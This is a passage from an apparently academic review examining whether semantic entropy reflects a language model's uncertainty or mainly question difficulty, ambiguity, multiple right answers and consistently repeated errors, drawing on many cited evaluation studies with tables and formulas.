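Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well one can predict a model's errors from the questions alone. They passed each question through Sentence-BERT, a text encoder that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier to predict from those numbers whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The encoder had no access to Llama's internal state, and with only 22.7 million parameters, it should store very few facts.

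The AUROC was 0.83 on ParaRel and between 0.67 and 0.70 on four other sets of short factual questions. Seo and colleagues identify several features that the classifier could have used. Llama does better in some subjects than others, so a question's subject helps predict whether Llama will answer it correctly. A blind guess has a 50% chance of being right when a question has two options. Some questions have several right answers but the reference lists only one, so models are often marked wrong on them.

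Removing these shortcuts lowered the AUROC. It fell from about 0.70 to 0.55 when Seo and colleagues took the two-option questions out of HotpotQA, and from 0.83 to 0.58 on ParaRel when they tested the classifier on subjects absent from its training data.

The classifier learned from Llama's errors, so it doesn't measure population difficulty exactly. If Llama is unusually weak in history, the classifier can learn that. But its success shows that a predictor can reach an AUROC of around 0.7 on these datasets without any access to the information the model has about the particular question.

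Seo and colleagues use the question-only result to estimate a model's "self-awareness". They train a second classifier on Llama's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers, and subtract the question-only AUROC from this classifier's AUROC. On ParaRel the difference is 0.06 in the original data and 0.13 with new subjects. They state that the subtraction makes sense only for classifiers trained on hidden states, which can represent what a question is about. It doesn't apply to semantic entropy, which is a single number.

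They did, however, test how confidence scores changed once the shortcuts were gone. Their confidence score is an average of the highest token probabilities at the start of the answer. A second version first instructs the model to answer in one word. The AUROCs on ParaRel were:

| Predictor of Llama 3 8B's errors | Original data | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.89 | 0.70 |
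| Confidence, ordinary prompt | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Confidence, one-word prompt | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Seo and colleagues report that the one-word score varied less across versions of the datasets than the classifiers did. This is encouraging for scores that don't learn from labelled errors, but the ordinary confidence score lost 0.11 on ParaRel even though it learns almost nothing from training data. A score can therefore depend on the mix of questions without being trained to.

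Semantic entropy could depend on question difficulty through the format of the questions. A yes-or-no question allows only two clusters, so its entropy can't exceed 0.69 nats, and a blind guess is right half the time. With ten samples, the entropy of an open question can reach 2.30 nats, and a blind guess is almost always wrong. If a model guesses blindly at equal numbers of both, nearly all its right answers are to yes-or-no questions, where entropy is low, and two-thirds of its wrong answers are to open questions, where entropy is high. Semantic entropy would then predict the wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.83, even though the model is equally ignorant of every answer.

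### Confounder or mediator

Defenders of the uncertainty interpretation could reply that difficulty may make the model uncertain. If so, the correlation between entropy and difficulty isn't a rival explanation, and controlling for difficulty also removes part of what semantic entropy is supposed to measure. Whether this reply works depends on how difficulty, varied answers and errors cause one another, and there are two simple possibilities.

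Question difficulty may cause varied answers and errors separately, with uncertainty playing no part in either. A long calculation offers many chances for mistakes, so a model may give different results each time and often be wrong even though it knows the method. Difficulty would then be what statisticians call a confounder, a common cause that makes variation and errors rise and fall together.

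On the second, difficulty makes the model uncertain, and this uncertainty is a mediator that leads to both varied answers and errors. For example, few texts mention an obscure fact, so the model has to guess. Comparing only equally difficult questions would remove much of the variation in uncertainty, so semantic entropy could look uninformative even if it measured uncertainty well.

Either possibility can explain the correlations that Bao and colleagues found, but they differ on two tests:

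| Test | Difficulty is only a confounder | Difficulty acts through uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of entropy among questions of equal population difficulty | 0.5 | Usually above 0.5 |
| A model's own entropy against another model's, as predictors of its errors | Equally good, if both track difficulty equally well | Its own is better, especially where the models disagree |

The word "usually" matters because an AUROC of 0.5 on the first test wouldn't refute the uncertainty interpretation. In the opening example, the model gets 30 of the 100 hard questions right. It might know 30 of the answers and repeat them in every sample, while its guesses at the other 70 vary widely. Entropy then separates right from wrong answers perfectly within the hard group, and the AUROC is 1. The model might instead have the same partial knowledge of all 100 and answer each one correctly 30 per cent of the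 time. Entropy is then the same for every question and the AUROC is 0.5, although entropy correctly reflects how unsure the model is of each answer.

A result well above 0.5 would show that entropy contains information about this model that isn't common to all models, such as which obscure facts it happened to learn. It wouldn't prove that the information concerns uncertainty, because a model can also have its own pattern of careless slips.

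### Errors among equally difficult questions

No published study appears to have run either test on semantic entropy. The closest to the first test is *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), which studied agents, meaning models that take several steps and use tools. Four models each answered 200 factual questions ten times, searching for and retrieving documents before answering. Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions each model took on a question. Models were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time on questions where they took at most two different sequences, and 41 to 65 per cent where they took four or more.

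Mehta then sorted the questions into bands by the average accuracy of the four models: 132 easy questions (at least 80 per cent), 32 medium ones and 36 hard ones (below 40 per cent). The table gives the difference in accuracy between consistent and inconsistent questions, in percentage points:

| Model | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard | Correlation, controlling for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
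| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 | −0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 | 0.01 |

The last column gives the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy with difficulty held constant. A negative value means that more varied behaviour goes with more errors. The link remains for three of the four models, but it is much weaker than the raw gaps suggest, and Mehta describes difficulty as the main confounder. The association remains strong only for Gemini. Mehta attributes the result for Claude to a ceiling effect, since Claude was both consistent and right on 68 per cent of the questions, which left little variation to explain.

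The reversals in the hard band came partly from the correctness labels. The matching rule rejected some answers that meant the same as the reference answer. Under a more permissive rule, all four gaps in that band were positive, between 9 and 16 points. Many of the figures are also based on few questions. For example, GPT-5 was inconsistent on only eight easy questions.

The difficulty bands are wide, so questions within a band still differ in difficulty, which can make consistency look more informative than it is. But Mehta's measure of difficulty includes the accuracy of the model under test, unlike the leave-one-out measure that Bao and colleagues used. Controlling for it removes part of the outcome that consistency should predict, which tends to make the remaining link look too weak.

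These results suggest that disagreement between runs isn't only a sign of general difficulty. They don't transfer directly to semantic entropy, because two runs can take different actions and reach the same answer. The same test would be easy to run on semantic entropy. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) did something similar for a classifier that predicts whether a model has solved a mathematics problem. For each of three models, the classifier had a higher AUROC than a model judge at all five of a dataset's difficulty levels.

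### Using one model to predict another's errors

The second test is to predict one model's errors from another model's entropy. If entropy only reflects a question's general difficulty, Llama's entropy should predict Qwen's errors about as well as Qwen's own does, provided the two models are similar in ability. Researchers have run this kind of test with other measures.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions would be correct. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6 per cent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 per cent. Xiao and colleagues take such results as evidence that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. But these two figures are weak evidence for that, because Llama got 78.3 per cent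 of the questions right and always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

When the predictor was also given the answer, Qwen did better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen having learned more of the right answers. Such a difference could also confound a comparison of entropies, because a more capable model may have more information about which questions are hard.

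Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, provide a better test. They trained classifiers to predict a model's errors from its hidden states as it processed the question, and compared them with classifiers that used another model's hidden states. The main experiments tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics questions. On the full test sets, a model's own states had no reliable advantage. They gave no advantage for two of the three models on factual questions, or for any of the three on mathematics.

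Ashuach and colleagues suspected this was because the models tend to fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematics problems, so whatever predicts one model's errors will mostly predict the other's. They therefore tested the same classifiers only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

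On these questions, a model's own states did predict its factual errors better than another model's states. The advantage was consistent but small. In a version of the experiment that added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, it was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC for the three smaller models. There was still no advantage on mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that factual recall depends on what a particular model has stored, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mainly on its structure.

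This gives some reason to expect that semantic entropy also carries information about the particular model on factual questions, and less reason on mathematics. But hidden states hold far more information than one number computed from ten samples, so the expectation needs testing. A test on all questions would probably miss the effect, because if two models agree on 80 per cent of questions, a score that reflects only general difficulty will do nearly as well as one that reflects the model's own knowledge.

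Other researchers have combined models by comparing their answers. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, scored GPT-4o's answers to factual questions by how much they differed from other models' answers. This gave an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 when they used the differences among GPT-4o's own samples. Gorbett (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, instead uses the probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. Both methods use the second model's knowledge of the subject to check a particular answer. A second model's entropy would show only how much its own answers vary, so neither result shows whether one model's entropy can substitute for another's.

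A stricter test of semantic entropy would take the questions that exactly one of two models gets wrong and check whether that model has the higher entropy. Both models answer the same question, so its general difficulty can't explain the difference. One would first have to convert each model's entropies to ranks, because a weaker model may have higher entropy and make more errors overall. Bao and colleagues already have most of the necessary data, since they computed entropies for four models on the same 500 problems in each set. Their problems are all mathematical, though, and the results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a difference between models is more likely to appear on factual questions.

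## Questions with more than one right answer

A model's answers can vary even when it has learned everything relevant to a question, because some questions have more than one right answer. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives an example from AmbigQA, a dataset of real search questions, many of them ambiguous. The question is which type of rock is most common in the Earth's crust. Granite is right for the continental crust, and mafic rock, dark rock such as basalt, is right for the oceanic crust. A model that has learned both facts and names each rock half the time has a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats. It would have the same entropy if it had learned neither fact and picked between the two rocks at random.

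Asking which crust the user means would settle the rock question. Other questions are clear but have several right answers. If someone asks for one component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs, then heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. A model that gives each answer equally often has an entropy of 1.10 nats.

The effect on AUROC depends on whether the reference answers include every right answer. Suppose a model repeats the one right answer to each of 100 questions, and alternates evenly between two right answers to each of 100 others. If the references list only one of the two, the correctness judge marks about 50 answers wrong, all of them to questions with high entropy. The AUROC is then $(100 + 25)/150$, or 0.83, although the model made no mistakes. If the references list both, questions like these tend to lower the AUROC, because they add right answers with high entropy.

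### When variation tracks missing knowledge

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, worked out when the spread of a model's answers has to follow its epistemic uncertainty. They write $p^*$ for the true distribution of answers over meanings and $p$ for the model's distribution, and divide the total uncertainty as follows:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p^*, p) = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

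Semantic entropy is $H(p)$, which doesn't appear in this formula. The epistemic term measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones, whether or not the model is uncertain. A model that always gives the same false date for a battle has very high epistemic uncertainty by this definition.

If a question has only one right answer $y^*$, then $H(p^*)$ is zero and the epistemic term reduces to $-\log p(y^*)$. This term is 0.51 for a model that gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. Tomov and colleagues prove two results for this case.

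The first is that high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. If the entropy is at least $\delta$, no answer, including the right one, can have a probability above some limit $\alpha_\delta$, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least $-\log \alpha_\delta$. This is a form of Fano's inequality. With ten possible clusters and an entropy of 1.5 nats, the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.48 nats.

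The second result is that low entropy usually means low epistemic uncertainty, provided the model is accurate on average. If the entropy is at most 0.325 nats, the most common answer has a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is right, the epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.11. If it is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.1, and the epistemic uncertainty is at least 2.30. A model with a low average can't have many such cases. In general, if $\gamma$ is the minimum probability of the top answer and $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is the average of $-\log p(y^*)$ over all questions, then

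$$\Pr\big(\text{confidently wrong} \mid H(p) \le \delta\big) \;\le\; \frac{\bar{\mathcal{L}}}{-\log(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(H(p) \le \delta)}$$

Suppose 60 per cent of the questions have low entropy. If the average is 0.5, at most 36 per cent of these low-entropy questions can be confident errors. If the average is 1.5, the calculated limit exceeds 100 per cent, so it doesn't restrict the share of confident errors.

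Neither guarantee holds when a question may have several right answers. The model that names heat, fuel and oxygen equally often has zero epistemic uncertainty if all three are equally correct, because $p$ then equals $p^*$. If only one is correct, its epistemic uncertainty is $\log 3$, or 1.10. The samples are the same in both cases, so no score computed from them can distinguish the two cases. Tomov and colleagues prove this for every possible $p$.

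Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem. If three models each always name a different component of the fire triangle, their disagreement is as large as it can be, even though their pooled answers match the true distribution exactly.

### Reference distributions from word counts

To test this on real models, Tomov and colleagues needed to know $p^*$. They started from two datasets, AmbigQA and MAQA. AmbigQA pairs each ambiguous question with several more specific versions, each with its own answer (*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, 2026). *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) contains 2,042 questions that are clear but have several right answers.

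For each question, Tomov and colleagues took these steps:

1. A language model rewrote the question so that it asked for exactly one answer.
2. The same model picked out a keyword, such as the question's subject.
3. A search of English Wikipedia found the passages that contained both the keyword and one of the right answers.
4. A second model checked that each passage really stated the fact.
5. Each answer's share of the remaining passages became its probability.

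For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives an entropy of 1.09 nats. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, they were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives 0.63 nats. Discarding questions with an answer that never turned up left 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

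They then drew 30 answers per question from each model and measured how often the question with higher semantic entropy in a pair also had higher epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
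| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruct | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instruct | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The results are close to random on MAQA but better on AmbigQA, although Tomov and colleagues describe both as close to random. When they split the AmbigQA questions into those with high and low epistemic uncertainty, Gemma 3 12B's semantic entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78, depending on the threshold. They attribute this to the many AmbigQA questions for which one answer dominates the reference distribution.

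As Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the figure for TriviaQA rose from 0.78 to 0.93, while the figure for MAQA fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the right answers, so entropy and epistemic uncertainty are both high when they guess. Larger models know more of the answers, and the variation that remains depends less on missing knowledge.

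### Is a model that always says "Elsa" uncertain?

The reference distributions assume that an ideal model would name each right answer as often as Wikipedia does. Tomov and colleagues argue that a model with unlimited training data would match the frequencies in that data. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), which reuses the distributions, adds that the counts don't depend on any model's predictions. Both points are reasonable, but how often people write about an answer doesn't measure how correct it is.

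A model that names Elsa in all 30 samples is always right, and it may also have learned that Anna is a princess. But Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to any right answer that is missing from the samples, so the model's epistemic uncertainty comes out at almost 0.9 nats. A model that was right just over 40 per cent of the time on a single-answer question would get the same value. This matters most for the instruct versions, whose entropy was zero on most questions, because part of their apparent failure comes from repeatedly giving one right answer when there are others.

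The objection is weaker for the versions without that training, which vary their answers more and still score only 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA. But these experiments show that semantic entropy doesn't track how far a model's distribution is from the reference distribution. They didn't test whether it predicts wrong answers, and a model can be far from the reference distribution without ever giving a wrong answer.

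### Asking for one answer or for all of them

Yang and colleagues had reached the more favourable conclusion, using the original MAQA questions, that entropy and consistency remain useful for predicting errors when a question has several answers. On questions of world knowledge, the average AUROC of consistency was 0.81 with one right answer and 0.79 with several. The average AUROC of entropy fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

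The difference arises mainly because Yang and colleagues asked the models for all the answers at once, while Tomov and colleagues asked for one. A model that knows the judges of the first season of *Britain's Got Talent* lists the same three names every time if asked for all of them, so its responses agree. If asked for one, it can name a different judge in each sample. The entropy can therefore change while the model's knowledge stays the same. For the fire triangle, it is zero if the model always lists all three components, and 1.10 nats if it has to pick one and picks evenly.

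Yang and colleagues computed entropy as the spread of the model's probabilities at the first token of each listed answer, which isn't semantic entropy. Their consistency score, which measures how much five responses overlap, is closer to it. That score's results also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. When questions had several right answers instead of one, its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for Qwen 1.5 7B and rose from 0.76 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B.

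### Three versions of the same question

*Why Don't You Know?* separates the effect of ambiguity from the effect of having several right answers, while keeping the subject matter fixed. Each of its 539 single-answer questions has two variants. One has several right answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The other lacks a necessary detail, such as which building "that building" refers to. The correctness judge marks any response to this second variant wrong unless it asks for clarification.

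The table shows the study's rejection scores, averaged over five models. A score of 0 is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 is perfect.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Probability the model states |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.589 | 0.611 |
| Several right answers | 0.429 | 0.262 |
| One right answer, mixed with missing details | 0.444 | 0.422 |
| All three | 0.425 | 0.319 |

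All 16 methods in the study did worse on average when questions had several answers or lacked details. But 4 of the methods did slightly better on questions with several right answers than on single-answer questions for Llama 3.1 8B, and 7 did for Qwen 2.5 14B. Semantic entropy still predicts errors on questions with several answers, though less well than on single-answer questions. Among the 16 methods, it ranked sixth on average on single-answer questions and first on those with several answers.

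Questions with several right answers raised the uncertainty scores of correct responses, as in the fire triangle example. Questions with missing details received scores that were too low, because the models nearly always settled on one interpretation and answered consistently. These low scores failed to show that the questions were unclear, but they may still have reflected the models' uncertainty, since a model that overlooked the ambiguity may not have been uncertain.

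So the rock example, in which a model alternates between two readings, may not be typical. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found more evidence of this when they measured how well Llama 3.1 8B's semantic entropy separates ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. The AUROC was only 0.54 on AmbigQA and 0.56 on TriviaQA. Ambiguity can raise entropy, but in practice the effect seems weak.

### Adding ambiguity to the prediction

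Even so, semantic entropy predicts errors better on unambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained small networks to predict errors from six uncertainty scores, separately and together, and rated the networks by the same kind of rejection test. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy scored 0.68 on unambiguous questions and 0.46 on ambiguous ones. For Qwen3 14B, it scored 0.54 and 0.30.

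They then gave the error predictor information about ambiguity. One version uses two networks, $E_u$ for unambiguous questions and $E_a$ for ambiguous ones, and weights them by the estimated probability $\hat a$ that the question is ambiguous:

$$\hat c = (1 - \hat a)\,E_u(x) + \hat a\,E_a(x)$$

In one of their examples, the question is how many levels *Pac-Man* has. The acceptable answers are 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor that used semantic entropy alone gave a 74 per cent chance of error. In a related version that uses the ambiguity estimate and adjusts the error score directly, the predicted chance was close to zero.

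The gains extended to TriviaQA, which researchers usually treat as having one right answer per question. For Qwen3 14B and semantic entropy, the results were:

| Dataset | Entropy alone | With ambiguity labels | With estimated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |

Oddly, an estimate of ambiguity helps more than the label it is meant to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The estimate may instead draw on features that also reveal errors directly, in which case part of the gain has nothing to do with ambiguity. The labels provide a cleaner test, but their benefit also has a simpler explanation. On AmbigQA, they barely changed how well wrong answers were predicted among the ambiguous questions or among the unambiguous ones, so the gain came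 from ranking the two groups against each other. The models got ambiguous questions wrong more often, so the label partly measures difficulty.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that about 16 per cent of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, but their accuracy figures don't fit that share. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 82.9 per cent of all the questions, 85.7 per cent of the unambiguous ones and 79.9 per cent of the ambiguous ones, which is possible only if about 48 per cent were labelled ambiguous. The other models' figures imply nearly the same share. A Qwen model assigned these labels, possibly by a looser standard than the one used for the 16 per cent figure. On either figure, TriviaQA doesn't test only for missing knowledge, because some of its questions are ambiguous.

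### Tests against exact probabilities

A dataset with known probabilities would avoid the problems of counting words in Wikipedia. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built one, *ProbabilityBench*, by inventing the process that generates each case. In one of its three settings, an AI worker gives a file a 16-letter name. Half the time, the worker hides a secret letter at a fixed position in the name, and otherwise every letter is random. The reader learns only that the secret letter is one of $m$ letters.

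Suppose the letter at that position is one of the $m$. It had a chance of $1/m$ of appearing there if the worker hid the secret, and $1/26$ if not, so the probability that the worker hid it is

$$\frac{1/m}{1/m + 1/26} = \frac{26}{26 + m}$$

For $m = 8$ this is 0.765. The other two settings, peer review and credit risk, also have exact probabilities.

In their main experiments, Dai and colleagues asked 16 models to report a probability and measured its distance from the true one. These experiments don't test sampled answers or semantic entropy. More information didn't always reduce the distance. In the peer review setting, GPT-5.6 Luna's average distance rose from 0.199 with no solved examples to 0.411 with 50.

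Anyone could extend the benchmark by asking for a yes or a no several times, but it is unclear how a good model should answer. A model that has worked out the probability exactly might give its best guess, yes, every time, with an entropy of zero, or it might answer yes 76.5 per cent of the time, with an entropy of 0.55 nats. The benchmark could show which pattern real models follow, and whether their answers vary more when the true probability is closer to one half.

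### Which of the four readings suffer

These results count most strongly against the ignorance reading, in which a high score means that the model lacks knowledge. A model's entropy can differ greatly depending on whether it is asked for one answer or all of them, even though its knowledge is the same. Gemma's results on MAQA suggest that this problem gets worse as models learn more.

The doubt reading has the same difficulty in principle, since a model that names oxygen in one sample and fuel in the next may not doubt either answer. But none of these studies measured doubt independently, for example by offering the models bets or a chance to abstain. The error reading is weaker on questions with several right answers but still holds, because semantic entropy predicts errors on them better than chance. The variation reading is unaffected, since the answers do vary.

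A defender could reasonably limit the uncertainty interpretation to questions with one right answer. Someone would then have to identify those questions, and the ambiguity estimates that Staliūnaitė and colleagues used had an AUROC of only about 0.62 on TriviaQA. The restriction also makes the remaining evidence less informative, because on single-answer questions the theorems of Tomov and colleagues link entropy to epistemic uncertainty for any model that is accurate enough on average, whatever makes its answers vary.

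## Errors the model repeats consistently

Even on a clear question with one right answer, a model can give the same wrong answer in every sample, which makes the semantic entropy zero. Semantic entropy then fails to detect the error, but it may still measure the model's uncertainty correctly if the model is confident in that answer. Finding out whether the model is confident requires evidence about its state from something other than the samples.

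### How common repeated errors are

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classifies a model's errors by comparing its greedy answer to a question with 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if an entailment model finds that all 16 answers mean the same thing. Otherwise, it is an inconsistent error.

They counted both kinds in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the mistakes that remain, which tends to lower the AUROC of semantic entropy. If $s$ is the share of wrong answers that are self-consistent, then

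$$\mathrm{AUROC} = s\,A_{\text{con}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{inc}}$$

where $A_{\text{con}}$ and $A_{\text{inc}}$ are the AUROCs for self-consistent and inconsistent errors, each compared with the same right answers. Take 0.46 and 0.88, which are close to what Tan and colleagues found on average. A model with 20 self-consistent errors and 80 inconsistent ones has an overall AUROC of 0.80. If a larger model makes 20 of each and its right answers score as before, the AUROC drops to 0.67.

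The low temperature probably inflates the count of self-consistent errors. Suppose a model can give only two answers, each a single token, and the wrong one has a probability of 0.85 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 this rises to 0.97, and all 15 samples give the wrong answer 63 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent at temperature 1. Some self-consistent errors would therefore show variation at temperature 1, which Farquhar and colleagues use.

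### How four kinds of detector fare

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One test set combined right answers with self-consistent errors only, and another combined them with inconsistent errors only. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the four models and both subjects:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
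|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The AUROC figures for semantic entropy follow largely from how the two types of error are defined. Self-consistent errors have samples that agree, so nearly all of them score zero again on ten more samples at the same temperature. Right answers can't score below zero, and some score above it, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5. The AUROC for inconsistent errors is high because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for their varied samples.

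In this experiment, the prompt for P(True) contained only the question and one proposed answer, so P(True) couldn't depend on disagreement among samples. It still separated self-consistent errors from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.66, and with 0.75 for two of the models on trivia. These models tended to assign a lower probability of being true to the wrong answers they always repeated than to right answers. The lower probability could reflect doubt about the answer, which semantic entropy missed, or how hard the question is for models in general.

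### Misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Models learn many of the same misconceptions from text that people wrote. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu et al., 2026) computed semantic entropy on TruthfulQA from five samples per question at temperature 0.7. The mean was 0.060 nats for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, out of a possible 1.61, so the models rarely changed their answer whether it was right or wrong. Entropy was slightly higher for wrong answers, as expected, but its AUROC for predicting them was only 0.58.

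P(True) did no better on TruthfulQA. For Qwen2 7B, its AUROC was 0.48, compared with 0.93 to 0.95 on three other datasets with the same prompt. When asked directly, the model endorsed the misconceptions about as readily as the truth. Cho and colleagues conclude that signals from a model's output reflect what the model believes, not whether the belief is correct. On that view, semantic entropy near zero correctly indicated that the model was confident, although it was almost useless as a warning of error.

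Classifiers trained on the hidden states of four models complicate this, because they separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94. The hidden states might therefore have contained information that the misconceptions were false. But the researchers fed the models ready-made right and wrong answers from the dataset, while semantic entropy describes answers the model generates itself. Classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA also did poorly on other datasets, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five newer models in the comparison, so some of the signal isn't specific to misconceptions.

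Cho and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2 7B uses this information. When they shifted its activations along the direction that the classifier had learned, its error rate on TruthfulQA fell from 56 to 52 per cent. Shifting them the other way raised the error rate to 61 per cent. The information therefore has a small effect on what the model writes, which is weak evidence that the model doubted its answers.

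### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A misconception is at least what the model learned. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions to which the model had already shown that it knew the answer. They tested seven models in three steps:

1. They asked each question with three solved examples in the prompt, and collected one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5. They kept the question only if all six answers matched the reference.
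2. They asked it again after a short preamble. One preamble is a request for help with a school project, in the voice of a child. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test.
3. They kept the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty in three ways, one of which was semantic entropy from ten samples at temperature 1.

Such errors were uncommon. With the child's preamble, Mistral 7B got 691 of about 19,600 trivia questions wrong. But in the main comparisons, between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors were made with high certainty, meaning certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

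Some of the answers counted as repeated errors were probably not errors. Simhi and colleagues print six examples, and at least two of the "wrong" answers are defensible. One question asks for the measure of the number of different species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity". Gemma 2 9B's second answer was "species richness", which is the term ecologists use, but it counted as a hallucination with zero entropy. Another question asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. June Lockhart did in the original series and Molly Parker did in the remake, but only Lockhart counted as right. Other examples are real errors. Asked who wrote "The Climb", Llama 3.1 8B first correctly answered "Alexander", then switched to Miley Cyrus, who sang it, with near-zero entropy.

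Simhi and colleagues argue that the confident errors aren't noise, because many of the same questions produced them with both preambles. When they used semantic entropy to measure certainty, the overlap was 7 to 27 per cent, compared with 3 to 11 per cent for random sets of errors of the same size. But a question with an incomplete reference answer would also appear to produce errors with both preambles, so the overlap doesn't rule out labelling mistakes.

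The real errors show that low entropy isn't a sign that the model knows the answer it is giving. They are consistent with the view that high entropy means missing knowledge, since the model had the knowledge and the entropy was low. But they make it harder to interpret entropy as doubt, because no single firm belief explains why Llama gave "Alexander" every time without the preamble and "Miley Cyrus" almost every time with it. A defender could reply that a model given the Alice and Bob preamble is playing a student who makes mistakes. This reply works less well for the child's preamble, which is a request for help and gives the model no such role.

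### Right answers that never appear

Repeated sampling can also miss a right answer that the model has stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. If $R$ is the set of right answers to a question $q$, $W$ is the set of plausible wrong ones and $S$ is any score computed from the model, then the model's knowledge according to $S$ is

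$$K_q = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in R}\sum_{w \in W}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big]$$

This is similar to an AUROC computed within one question. External scores, such as P(True), use only the model's output probabilities. Internal scores can also use its hidden states, and the one tested here was a trained classifier. If the internal score ranks answers better than every external score, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

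They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, they found 40 per cent more knowledge with the internal score than with the external scores. The difference ranged from 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B to 57 per cent for Gemma 2 9B.

The researchers also drew 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1. On 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list. On 9 per cent of the questions, the internal score ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. An answer that is missing from 1,000 samples probably has a probability below 0.3 per cent, so the ten samples used for semantic entropy would almost never include it.

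Gekhman and colleagues didn't compute semantic entropy, but their result affects how to interpret both high and low scores. The entropy is high if the wrong answers name many different people, even though the model has stored the fact, and low if they nearly all name the same person, even though the hidden states favour someone else.

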